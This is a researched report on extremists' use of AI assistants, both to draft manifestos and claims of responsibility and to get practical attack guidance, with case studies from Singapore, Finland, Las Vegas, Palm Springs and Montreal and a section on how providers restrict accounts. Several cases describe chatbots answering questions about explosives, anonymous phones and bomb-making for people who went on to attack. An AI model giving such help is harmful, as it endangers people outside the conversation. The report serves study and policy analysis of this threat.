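# Extremist use of AI assistants to write communiqués and attack manuals, and how providers restrict accounts

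## Extremist texts, AI assistants and the means of restricting a user

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or model that a company offers to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. People use assistants to write letters, translate documents and work through practical problems, and some people who plan or commit political violence have used them for the same tasks. Some wanted help writing a text to accompany an attack, such as a manifesto or a letter claiming responsibility, and others asked how to carry out the attack. The company that runs an assistant, called the provider, can restrict or close a user's account and can report the user to the police.

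Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with 43 specialists in online abuse. Their paper, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, describes violent extremism as something that "glorifies, encourages, or facilitates violence to support ideological goals". This description covers words as well as deeds. Countries disagree over what the term covers and which groups it applies to, so a provider with users in many countries has no single legal standard to follow.

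### What the texts do for an attacker

A claim of responsibility is a text in which an attacker or group says it carried out a particular attack. A communiqué is a public statement by a militant group, often a claim of responsibility with a political argument attached. A manifesto sets out an attacker's beliefs and reasons, and the attacker usually releases it just before or after the attack. An attack manual tells others how to plan or carry out violence or sabotage. One document can serve several purposes. For example, the manifesto circulated by the Norwegian attacker of 2011 also contained instructions, and commentators have called it the first do-it-yourself guide for people acting alone (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022, *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*).

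Claims of responsibility followed attacks on Germany's power grid in September 2026. After sabotage at two electricity substations, security officials in two states said they could not rule out a foreign power. At several sites, investigators found letters that claimed the attacks and justified them as part of a fight against fossil fuels, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026), which mentions no use of AI. The newspaper taz also received a letter about one of the attacks, but Joswig (2026), in *Bekennerschreiben zu Anschlag in Jänschwalde aufgetaucht*, reported that its authenticity remained in doubt. The public can learn from such claims who acted and why, but only after someone has verified them, and journalists are often among the first to try.

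The most obvious motive for writing a communiqué is to take credit for an attack. *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), by the terrorism scholar Mahmut Cengiz in Small Wars Journal, describes a claim as an inexpensive signal that needs no technical skill and keeps rivals from taking the credit. But a claim also invites retaliation and can put off supporters, so most attackers stay silent. Groups claimed roughly 60 per cent of attacks in the 1970s and fewer than 15 per cent in the 1990s, and from 2018 to 2022 the yearly share was mostly between 8 and 13 per cent. Some groups also claim attacks they did not commit, to look stronger than they are.

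Between 2021 and 2024 anarchists claimed 77.1 per cent of their attacks, jihadist groups 29.5 per cent and right-wing extremists 11.1 per cent. Cengiz takes these differences as a sign that ideology and organisation shape the decision to claim an attack. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) argues instead that groups of every ideology follow the same strategic logic. The percentages cannot show which view is right, because groups with different beliefs also choose different targets and expect different reprisals. AI-written claims seem most likely to appear in the movements that claim their attacks more often.

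The low right-wing figure does not mean that right-wing attackers write little. Eight of the ten whom Kupper and colleagues studied left a manifesto, although the researchers chose that sample to study copying, and it cannot be taken to represent attackers in general. A manifesto lets attackers justify the violence, present themselves as members of an online movement, and shape the news coverage even when they expect to be dead or in custody. Several of the eight wrote interviews with themselves, which news media then repeated, often without checking the content.

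Imitation is the best-documented effect. Kupper and colleagues distinguish contagion, a cluster of similar attacks within weeks of a widely reported one, from copycat violence, in which people imitate both the act and the actor months or years later. A Norwegian attacker in August 2019 had reportedly watched the video of the Christchurch mosque shootings, but decided to act only after reading the manifesto, eight days before his attack. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that tracks extremism, found that 23 per cent of the manifesto by the Buffalo attacker of May 2022 matched the Christchurch text word for word. Kupper and colleagues think live video is stronger propaganda than text, because it is more intimate and viewers can follow it whatever language they speak.

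Communiqués can invite imitation without presenting a hero to copy. In early 2023, a left-wing extremist alliance in Germany published a call named "Switch-Off". In *Switch-Off*, Jugl-Kuntzsch analyses the call as a join-in campaign that offers a broad common frame for actions against capitalism and environmental destruction. Claims of responsibility glorify the attackers, which helps to draw in recruits, and they may also sway financiers and sympathisers, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out. According to Cengiz, groups that mainly want to frighten people often prefer to stay anonymous, although a claim can increase the fear by making the intent clear.

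Attack manuals predate the internet. Europol, the EU's police agency, traces modern ones to anarchist groups of the late 1800s and notes that an Irish volunteers' magazine carried how-to sections as early as the 1920s. Online jihadist magazines later adopted the format. Conway, Parker and Looney found that instruction was a core component of *Inspire*, the magazine of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which aimed to rouse its readers and show them how to act. *Trucks, Knives, Bombs, Whatever*, a study of pro-Islamic State channels on the messaging service Telegram, counts as instructional material any published information on how to assist a terrorist group effectively and without attracting notice, not just information about weapons.

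Extremist texts have readers both inside and outside the movement. Sympathisers read them for ideas and for models to follow, and *Prolific, Digital, and Violent* describes a connected online community that maintains far-right texts as a growing body of literature. Police officers and journalists read them to identify the attacker. In 1995 The New York Times and The Washington Post agreed to publish a 35,000-word manifesto by a serial bomber who had promised to stop if a major publication printed it. The head of the FBI and the US Attorney General encouraged them to do so, according to Logically Facts' *Terrorists read your articles too*. The bomber's brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and the FBI arrested the bomber the following year.

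### What an assistant could contribute

Much of the work behind such texts is ordinary office work. An assistant can turn notes into a draft, correct the grammar, shorten a rambling argument and arrange it under headings. It can also translate for attackers who want to reach readers abroad, such as the Swedish teenager who attacked his school in 2021 and wrote his announcement in English. Baele writes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that to publish in several languages in 2014 and 2015, Islamic State needed affiliates who knew them. An assistant now does that work in seconds.

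An AI assistant can also change a writer's style. The 1995 case shows why someone might want that, since familiar phrasing gave the bomber away. Cengiz observes that a claim of responsibility made soon after an attack is hard to fake convincingly. An assistant that fluently imitates a group's house style could weaken one check on false claims, though it would not supply the early timing or inside knowledge that make a claim credible. The writer also takes on a new risk, because drafting a manifesto in an ordinary account may leave the provider with dated versions of it.

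A person can also use an assistant for research and guidance, asking it to summarise past attacks, explain a technical subject, or give step-by-step advice and answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong. Baele reproduces a list of thirteen ways extremists could use AI. Most concern communication or deception, and only one is "violence advice". He judged that actual use was still "sporadic and disjointed", in a chapter whose latest examples date from the spring of 2025.

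Help with writing and help with the attack need separate treatment. Help with writing changes what an attacker says publicly. It may make a text clearer, longer or available in more languages, which may increase its influence on later readers, but the attack can go ahead without it. Help with the attack affects whether it happens, whether it works and how many people it hurts. The form of a request does not settle which kind of help it is, since translating an attack manual looks like language work but gives instructions to people who could not read them before.

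Uplift is the help an assistant gives beyond what the person could have got from other sources, so any estimate of it needs a baseline. For writing, that baseline is fairly high. The Buffalo attacker needed no AI to produce a long document; half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he took 49 of the 67 questions in his self-interview unchanged from the Christchurch manifesto. Kelley and colleagues' experts nevertheless expect generative AI to make harmful content easier to produce and to increase its volume, and Baele stresses savings in time, money and skilled staff. Those savings should matter more to a propaganda team that publishes every week than to a lone attacker who needs one text.

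Would-be attackers already have more than a century of manuals to draw on, many of them online, but reading a manual is not the same as carrying out its instructions. Holbrook (2015) followed one case in detail and contrasted the way propagandists present learning from online material with the hurdles people meet in practice. Estimates of uplift divide on this point. If would-be attackers mostly fail for lack of information, an assistant adds little to what a search already finds. If they fail because they cannot apply the information, an assistant that answers questions about their particular difficulties might add a good deal more than a printed manual, though they would still need the materials, the nerve and the manual skill.

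### How a user reaches an assistant

What a provider can learn about a user depends on how that person reaches the assistant. With a free account, the provider normally holds an email address or phone number, technical data such as the network address, and the conversations. Some assistants also answer people who have not signed in, in which case the provider has the conversation and technical data but no registered contact details. A paid account adds payment details, usually including a name that a bank or card company has checked.

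To use a model through a programming interface, a developer opens an account, receives a secret key and writes software that sends text to the model and receives its answers. The provider can tell which customer's key was used for a request, but not necessarily who typed the text. It can usually process the text, although some business contracts limit how long it may keep the text or whether its staff may read it. Thousands of people may also use an assistant through a third party's app, which has its own sign-up page and rules. The app company knows the user, but the provider may see only a stream of requests from one business customer, perhaps with a code number for each person.

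The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) describes users who connected through VPNs, which hide a person's location. OpenAI still tied the accounts to Russia and banned them. This example can mislead readers about how easily a provider can identify a lone user, because the propaganda operation ran across several social media platforms and left many accounts and posts to compare. A person who asks a few questions under a false name leaves much less evidence.

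### Restrictions and referrals

A provider has eight main measures, and its choice turns largely on how grave and how certain the misuse looks:

- Refusal: the assistant declines a request, and the account stays as it was.
- Warning: the provider tells the user that a request or a pattern of use breaks its rules.
- Ended conversation: the provider closes one exchange, and the user may start another.
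- Reduced access: the user loses certain features or models, or can send fewer requests.
- Suspension: the provider locks the account for a set time or until it has finished a review.
- Ban: the provider closes the account for good and usually forbids the person to open another.
- Cutting off a business customer: the provider cancels a company's key, and everyone who uses that company's app loses the model behind it.
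- Withdrawing a service: the provider takes a feature, a model or a whole product away from all users.

The list applies to models that the provider runs on its own computers or through a partner. It does not apply to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

Referral, a provider's report of a user to the police or another authority, is a separate decision from a ban. A provider can ban someone without reporting them, or report them while their account is still open. A ban enforces a contract, and the provider can impose one without knowing who the user is. A referral rests on a judgement about danger to people outside the conversation, and is only useful if the police can find the user. A novelist banned by mistake loses a tool and can appeal, but one reported by mistake may be visited by the police.

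### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about extremist use of AI assistants comes from several sources. Case files, such as indictments, court exhibits and police statements, can show what one person asked and what the assistant answered, but not how common such requests are or what the person would have done without the assistant. Monitoring of extremist channels, the method used in *Trucks, Knives, Bombs, Whatever*, shows what supporters recommend and share with one another but misses what they do in private. Controlled tests, in which researchers put requests to an assistant under known conditions, measure how readily an assistant helps, but not whether real attackers make such requests or could use the answers.

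Providers' own records are the most extensive source, but each provider sees only its own products, and outsiders see only what it publishes. An espionage case gives an idea of how detailed these records can be. *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic traced one hacker group's use of Claude against more than 20 organisations from December 2025 to August 2026.

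Researchers who track AI-assisted hacking face the same patchy evidence and grade it accordingly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, listed 289 reported attacks by mid-November 2026 and rated 146 of them as confirmed, which requires a statement from the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts. It rates a case as suspected when the claim of AI use rests on the attacker's own word. For 201 of the 289 attacks, it found only one independent publisher. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its totals count only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. That caution applies at least as strongly to extremist violence, because the attacker may be dead and the conversation may stay on a company's servers until an investigator thinks to ask for it.

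## Case files: manifestos and claims of responsibility written with AI

The clearest case of an assistant writing an attacker's texts comes from Singapore, where the authorities stopped the attack. A 17-year-old used an AI chatbot to generate a pledge of allegiance to Islamic State and his attack manifesto, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals* (2026), which reproduces home affairs minister K Shanmugam's May 2026 answer to a member of parliament. The authorities had detained the teenager in September 2024.

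Singapore's Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* reports that the boy had planned a stabbing in which he wanted to die, and had walked the route from his home that June. He had also written a declaration of armed jihad against non-Muslims, which he meant to release before the attack to inspire other Muslims to violence. This declaration fits the description of the manifesto that the chatbot generated, but the minister's answer does not make clear whether they are the same document.

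Shanmugam stated the use of AI as a fact, and the department had investigated the boy, so the claim deserves more weight than a journalist's guess. It deserves less than evidence tested in court. The Internal Security Act lets the government hold people without trial, so prosecutors did not have to produce the conversations, and a defence lawyer could not ask how much of the wording was the boy's own. The minister did not name the assistant, quote the requests or mention any action against the account.

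In July 2025 the department said it had no indication that anyone had used AI in a terrorist attack plot in Singapore. The Week's *Singapore warns of elevated terror threat amid rising extremist ideologies* (2025) quotes that statement alongside the boy's AI-generated oath, which the department cited as an example of new technology in self-radicalisation cases. The department evidently did not count generating the oath as using AI in the plot.

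No provider appears to have announced that it closed an account or withdrew a service over an AI-written claim of responsibility, communiqué or attack manual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, which include influence operations and conventional weapons but not extremist writing. The omission is only weak evidence that such writing is rare, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and left out typical misuse. A provider could also close the account of someone drafting a manifesto without announcing it.

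### The Pirkkala manifesto

On the morning of 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at the Vähäjärvi school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. He had sent a manifesto to the newspaper Iltalehti shortly before. Iltalehti passed it to the police and the emergency centre, according to MTV Uutiset, the news service of a Finnish broadcaster. Police arrested the boy 12 minutes after the alarm. All three girls survived with superficial wounds. The boy had filmed the attack, and the video spread on social media.

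*Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) describes the manifesto as a single page of bullet points in Finnish, with little of the personal history and grievance that usually fill such documents. In it, the boy gave the time and place of the attack and said the victims would be girls. He wrote that he wanted to do something significant and exciting and expected two to four years in prison. He called himself an atheist existentialist, listed his favourite games, films and series, and linked to playlists. About half of the page covered preparing and carrying out the attack, ending with a ten-point list of what he would do on the day.

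On the day of the attack, police had "no reason to doubt" that the text was his, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Student stabs three girls in Finland* (2025). Two days later, the lead investigator told the Finnish news agency STT that there was a "very strong assumption" that he had written it, MTV Uutiset reported. The court later quoted the manifesto as his own work.

It is much less certain what AI contributed to the manifesto. According to the manifesto, the boy had prepared for six months and used ChatGPT to do so, but this claim is about planning and came from someone who wanted attention. Police findings that emerged later, with the trial, included hundreds of searches made with artificial intelligence before the attack, according to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The searches covered subjects including violence, earlier school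 shootings, police procedures and manifestos. Yle's report names no assistant, and "searches using artificial intelligence" could refer to a chatbot, a search engine with AI answers, or both.

The boy's searches about manifestos come closest to showing that an assistant helped write his. Yle does not report the wording of the searches or the answers he got, so he may have asked what earlier attackers wrote, asked how such a text is usually laid out, or requested a finished draft. Only a finished draft would make the manifesto AI-written in the ordinary sense.

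Later accounts have often claimed more than this. Solea, citing news reports and the manifesto, writes that ChatGPT helped with the document itself, but then calls its part in the wording plausible and unconfirmed. By March 2026 the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, summarising a campaign group's research, was describing a boy who "produced a manifesto and a plan allegedly using a chatbot". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) is more careful. It separates the manifesto's claim about planning from the court reporting on AI queries, and it does not list the manifesto as a product of ChatGPT.

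Solea suggests that an assistant may have structured the ten-point list and may even have supplied the references to existentialism and determinism. If it did supply those references, the text would be a poor guide to what the boy believed, which matters to anyone who studies manifestos for motive. But both features are weak evidence of AI use, because people wrote numbered lists and dabbled in existentialism long before 2022. The page's brevity counts slightly against a machine draft, since an assistant asked for a complete manifesto would probably have included the justifications that this one lacks.

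The trial did not settle what part software played in writing the plan, and it had little reason to. The prosecutor sought convictions for three attempted murders, while the boy admitted only to attempted manslaughter. The court found that he had decided beforehand to stab women and that he sought to kill and to become famous for it, MTV Uutiset reported. A plan sent to a newspaper is strong evidence on those points whether or not software helped to phrase it. The court convicted him on all three counts but imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. The health authority ordered him into involuntary treatment, and the court ordered him to pay the girls about 39,600 euros.

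Nobody has said publicly which account he used, whether an assistant refused any of his requests, or whether a safeguard flagged them. According to Baumgartner's *AI at the Centre* (2025), OpenAI had not acknowledged by July 2025 that he used ChatGPT. Without those answers, the case cannot show that a provider missed a warning, though people often cite it as if it did.

### German sabotage texts without reported AI use

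Three sets of texts by militants in Germany in 2026 show how much people can write with no reported help from AI. In January, a letter in the name of the Volcano Group, a label left-wing militants have used since 2011, claimed responsibility for an attack that cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes in Berlin. A group calling itself "Kommando Angry Birds" included a 36-page manual with its claim of responsibility. The letters about the attacks on the power grid followed in September, and news reports described them as handwritten.

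German militants have been writing long political justifications like these for their attacks since the 1970s, so a new writer has hundreds of examples to follow. The writer needs to know the movement's arguments and vocabulary, have an evening or two to write, and have a way to get the text to a newspaper or a sympathetic website. An AI assistant could make the writing faster, but it is less useful to someone who already knows the arguments and is writing in their first language.

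Length alone is not evidence of AI use, since the manifestos of 1995 and 2011 were far longer and predate AI assistants. A 36-page manual does take more work than a letter, and an assistant looks most useful for this kind of document because someone has to gather and arrange the material. But the militants evidently had the patience for that work.

The September letters had the fewest resources behind them. The attacks took place at two sites on Tuesday 1 September, and by Thursday evening a letter about the one near Jänschwalde, in Brandenburg, had reached the press. It pointed to a single attacker, with a trail leading to North Rhine-Westphalia, according to n-tv's *Bekennerschreiben nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk deutet auf Einzeltäter hin* (2026). Schmalenberg's *Fahndung nach Sabotage in NRW* (2026) reports that the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger had two letters, one about Jänschwalde and one about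 Bergheim, and that the writer threatened further attacks. Police were soon looking for a 48-year-old man, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Anschläge auf Umspannwerke* (2026). If one man did write the letters, he got national coverage within about two days using pen and paper.

The handwritten letters could have been copied from an AI draft, but no report suggests that they were, and a writer using AI to stay anonymous would probably not give the police a sample of his handwriting. In September, journalists and investigators wanted to know whether the letters came from the attacker, and knowing whether AI had drafted them would not have answered that question.

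### How anyone could know

Six kinds of evidence could show that an assistant wrote a text. They differ a great deal in strength.

Chat logs are the best evidence that a manifesto was written with AI. They contain the user's requests and the assistant's answers, with timestamps, so investigators can compare the answers with the finished manifesto. If whole paragraphs appear in the conversation a day before the attacker released them, there is little doubt that AI was used. The log also shows how much the person contributed, which can't be reliably determined from the finished text alone. The user may have written the manifesto, pasting in four pages of notes and asking for corrections, or mostly commissioned it with a single-line request.

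A chat log is tied to an account, so prosecutors still have to show who was typing. The issue came up in Florida, where the attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and an account linked to the suspect in a university shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). That case concerns practical advice rather than a manifesto, but prosecutors would have to identify the user in either case. Investigators usually do this through a phone number, a payment record, a network address or personal details in the conversation.

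Seized phones and computers can supply that link, and sometimes the conversation itself. They may hold browser history, saved drafts and copies of chats that the user has deleted from the account. If the person ran an open-weight model at home, the device is probably the only source, because no company has logs. Finnish police have not said whether they recovered the Pirkkala searches from the boy's devices or from a provider.

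An attacker's admission of using AI is direct evidence, but it may be a false claim made to look technically clever or to shift part of the blame onto a company. The Pirkkala manifesto contains an admission about using AI in planning, and the hundreds of AI searches give it some support but do not confirm the name of the product. Courts in many countries look for corroboration even when a defendant confesses to the crime itself, and a remark about software should be corroborated too.

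Leftover formatting is the evidence of AI use that an ordinary reader is most likely to spot. Text copied from an assistant may contain stray symbols that marked headings or bold type, bracketed blanks for the user to fill in, or an offer to revise the draft. Such an offer in the middle of a communiqué would be fairly persuasive evidence. Neat bullet points and frequent dashes would be much weaker evidence, since plenty of people write that way. A careful writer can remove all these traces in a minute, and someone could also plant them to discredit a rival's genuine claim.

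Detection software estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, identified 26 per cent of the AI-written English texts in the company's test and wrongly marked 9 per cent of the human ones as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. That same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly marked more than half as AI-written.

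With those error rates, most of the texts a detector marks as AI-written can be human-written when few of the texts it checks are AI-written. Suppose the police hold 1,000 extremist texts, and an assistant wrote 50 of them. A detector with OpenAI's 2023 figures would correctly mark 13 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 86 of the other 950. Only roughly one in eight marked texts would be AI-written, and the detector would miss 37 AI-written texts.

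Newer detectors do much better on suitable material. When the economists Jabarian and Imas compared detectors in 2025, the best commercial one wrongly flagged almost no human-written passages of medium or greater length as AI, while a free, open-source detector performed far worse. Solea's statement that no technology can accurately detect AI text is therefore too sweeping for a long document in English, but it is sensible for the Pirkkala manifesto, a single page of Finnish bullet points. Short texts give a detector little to measure, and error rates from English essays do not carry over to other languages or to the stock phrases of militant prose. Detection is harder still when a person writes a draft, has an assistant polish it and then rewrites half of it.

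Comparing writing styles can help show whether the same person wrote two texts, which is a different question from whether AI was used. It helped identify the Unabomber in the 1990s because his brother had letters to compare with the manifesto. If a manifesto does not resemble its supposed author's schoolwork or messages, AI use is one possible explanation, but the person may also have copied the text or had a co-author. Investigators should check for copying first, because much of the Buffalo manifesto was taken word for word from an earlier one.

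A court would probably accept a log that matches the text and comes from an account tied to the defendant, especially if a seized device holds a copy. It might also accept an admission supported by such a log or copy. A detector score should not persuade it without other evidence, partly because even a perfect detector could not identify who requested the text. US federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, but nobody has published one for detectors used on extremist communiqués. Finnish and German judges have more freedom in weighing evidence, but they would also lack that error rate.

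Providers are in a much better position than the police to establish that AI wrote a manifesto, because they already have the conversation in which their own assistant drafted it and don't have to infer AI authorship from style. Their difficulty is telling whether the person asking for an angry manifesto means it.

### What AI changed in each case

In Pirkkala, AI made no measurable difference to the manifesto. The boy wrote in Finnish for a Finnish newspaper, so he did not need translation. He had spent six months preparing, so saving an hour on a one-page text would hardly have mattered. The text reached the public because he sent it to the press and then stabbed three people. He did not try to stay anonymous, since the manifesto gave his age and he planned to call the police and surrender after the attack. If anything, his AI searches gave investigators more evidence against him. Whether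 the AI's answers affected the attack itself is a separate question that belongs with the cases of attackers who asked for practical guidance.

The argument that AI helped is stronger in the Singapore case. A 17-year-old may struggle to write a formal oath or a call to arms in a convincing religious register, and an assistant can produce both in seconds. But Islamic State pledges were already public, and he could have copied one. The authorities detained him before he could release the manifesto as planned, so it had no reach of its own. At most, AI saved him time and effort, and nobody has published the drafts that would show how much.

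An assistant could also affect the writer more than the readers. Shanmugam warned that chatbots can affirm a person's radical beliefs through personal, interactive replies, and drafting a manifesto together would give them many chances to do so. Putting an intention into polished words might make it feel more settled. But the boy had been preparing the attack in other ways, such as rehearsing his route, and the official accounts don't show that the chatbot strengthened his resolve. Testing the idea would require comparing the full, dated conversation with what he did on the days between chats.

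## Case files: attackers who asked an assistant for practical guidance

Six days after an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, police published some of the questions the attacker had asked ChatGPT. Most other case files that mention AI use describe it in only a sentence or two. Even in the Las Vegas case, the public learned far more about the questions than about ChatGPT's answers.

### The Las Vegas explosion

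On 1 January 2025, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel, and the vehicle exploded. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the blast caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, believed the soldier had planned something more destructive. The soldier left notes calling the explosion a stunt to wake the country up to its troubles.

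In the days before the attack, he asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, fireworks laws, where to buy supplies, and how to get a phone without giving his name. CBS News and Fortune (2025) both took these details from the police. He asked the questions over about an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) dates his questions about explosives to the day before he rented the vehicle in Denver. A question about fireworks laws looks more suspicious when the same person also asks about explosives and an anonymous phone, though plenty of people have harmless reasons to ask about those laws.

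ChatGPT answered at least some of the questions. An OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The warnings were part of ChatGPT's answers, not a notice from OpenAI about his account. News reports mention no account restriction or referral before the explosion. OpenAI later said it was working with investigators.

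OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the answers as public information, but the description is plausible for much of the list. State governments publish their fireworks laws, and shops advertise their addresses. The claim is harder to assess for the questions about explosives without seeing the answers, because "publicly available" covers both the first result of a web search and a passage in an obscure technical document. An assistant that finds and explains such a passage saves the reader some work, even if it reveals nothing secret.

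Tom's Hardware described some of the answers as crucial to the plan. Both that description and OpenAI's statement can be true, because a plan can depend on a fact that anyone could look up, and an answer supplying that fact could provide very little uplift. The soldier's military background probably reduced the uplift further, although, judging by his questions, there were things he did not know or wanted to check.

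McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. Officials had the soldier's questions to ChatGPT, but that day they were still working out how the device worked and what had set off the explosion. The sheriff's remark is therefore better evidence that the soldier consulted ChatGPT than that its advice made the device work. Experts the Review-Journal interviewed disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was concerning, though many thought that AI policy was lagging behind the technology.

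GNET, an academic research network on extremism and technology, reviewed public cases and found none in which generative AI had supplied a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. That finding covers only the cases public at the time, and outsiders had seen few of the assistants' answers in them. GNET also doubted whether at least two of the three cases it discussed counted as terrorism.

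Nobody appears to have noticed the conversation before the attack. The soldier had no criminal record, and officials said they had not been investigating him, according to a news report carried by Techyes. Police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch when they announced the ChatGPT findings.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. He believed nobody should be born without consenting to it. Public information about his use of AI comes from the prosecution of another man, who shared his views and allegedly sent him large quantities of chemicals for making explosives. Prosecutors charged that man with providing material support to terrorists.

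The AI evidence takes up one sentence in the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises the affidavit filed with the complaint. Records from an "AI chat application" show that the bomber researched how to make powerful explosions. He did so three days before the other man came to stay with him, which puts the research on 22 January, almost four months before the attack. The department did not name the application or describe its answers, so the public cannot tell whether it refused, gave a warning or helped. Unlike in the Las Vegas case, there is no provider's account to compare with the prosecutors'.

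News reports differ on who used the chatbot. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* attributes the search to the accused supplier. The Los Angeles Times (2025), citing the complaint, and the Justice Department both attribute the research to the bomber, and their version is more reliable. The difference would have mattered at a trial, because a search by the supplier would have been evidence of what he knew about the chemicals' intended use.

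The bomber also had sources of help other than the chatbot. According to the affidavit, the two men spent part of a two-week visit "running experiments" in a garage, where investigators later found large amounts of chemicals. The chatbot could have saved them time or corrected a mistake, but they could also have learned what they needed from published material, each other or trial and error. Prosecutors did not need to separate these sources in the complaint, which was meant to show that the supplier had helped.

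No court will test the account, because both the accused man and the bomber are dead. The accused man died in custody on 24 June 2025, according to the Cliffipedia online encyclopedia article *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. The bomber was already dead and never faced charges. An investigator's sworn statement to a court deserves more weight than a remark at a press conference, but no defence lawyer ever challenged this one, and the Justice Department noted that a complaint is only an allegation.

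Investigators identified the supplier through a phone they recovered at the scene. The chat records could have come from that phone, another device, or the company behind the application. If they came from the company, it had held evidence of the bomber's interest in explosives since January, though a single search about explosives is weak evidence that someone intends to bomb a clinic.

### The Montreal arrest

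In Montreal, police intervened before anyone was hurt. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, announced the arrest of a young man on 21 August 2026 in *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026). They suspected him of planning an attack at a school in the city, and alleged that he had used artificial intelligence "in the potential planning of an attack" and posted threats on Telegram. A police spokesman told the news agency AFP that the suspect sympathised with neo-Nazi ideology and had threatened Muslim, Haitian and LGBTQ people, according to Teraz.sk's *Kanadská polícia prekazila plánovaný útok na školu, upozornila naň FBI* (2026).

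The police's wording could refer to a long conversation about tactics, a few questions about the school or a generated image. The RCMP did not name a product or provider, or say whether an assistant had refused anything.

On the day of the arrest, police had not charged the young man with a crime, though the RCMP said charges might follow. They wanted a peace bond, a court order that sets conditions on a person because others reasonably fear what he might do. A judge can impose one without finding that the person has committed an offence. Granting the bond would show that the court took the danger seriously, but it would not establish what he had asked an assistant or what he got back.

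The investigation began with intelligence from the FBI a few weeks before the arrest. *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI* (Rowe, 2026) also reported the tip. Neither account explains how the FBI learned of him. An American provider could have referred him to the FBI, but the agency could equally have seen his Telegram posts or come across him while investigating someone else. Until an official says where the tip came from, the arrest is not evidence that a provider's safeguards worked or failed.

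### Other cases since 2025

Other cases have weaker evidence or a less clear connection to political violence. In Israel, a teenager tried to stab a border policeman at a police station in March 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes this account from a report by the Middle East Media Research Institute. The quoted passage omits what he asked and how anyone learned that he had used ChatGPT, and an attack like this requires no technical knowledge.

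The same report lists the New Orleans attacker, who killed 14 people on 1 January 2025 and had used smart glasses with AI features. This does not show that he asked an assistant anything. Lists of "AI-enabled" attacks grow quickly when they include any device with AI in it, and readers interested in assistants have to exclude those cases.

The explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 may be the deadliest attack that a research group has linked to a chatbot. According to Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported the finding in July 2026. So far, the finding rests on an outside organisation's research, not on a police or court record. If Indian investigators confirm it with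 logs or seized devices, the case will be important because most of the others involve one person acting largely alone.

Florida's investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting may have much better evidence than the Montreal case, because prosecutors have reviewed the conversations. But an investigation alone does not prove the allegations, and the shooting may not have been political.

*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) lists Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Singapore, Israel and the Finnish school stabbing as confirmed cases of extremists conversing with generative AI while planning attacks. "Confirmed" does not fit every case. Police published the questions from the Las Vegas case, but nobody has publicly confirmed which product the boy in the Finnish case used. Allen also mentions a French case, still before the courts, in which a chatbot may have helped radicalise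 a young person.

The most recent case in which a court has heard a chatbot's replies dates from 2021. A 19-year-old Englishman spent several weeks talking to a character on Replika, a companion app, and then went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and prosecutors read parts of the conversation aloud in court. The replies were mainly approving and affectionate. They are relevant to radicalisation, but they contained little that would help anyone carry out an attack.

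### How many cases researchers have found

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* on 28 October 2026. The review counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It then analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. The first figure is a minimum, and the twelve plots may not all fall within the same period.

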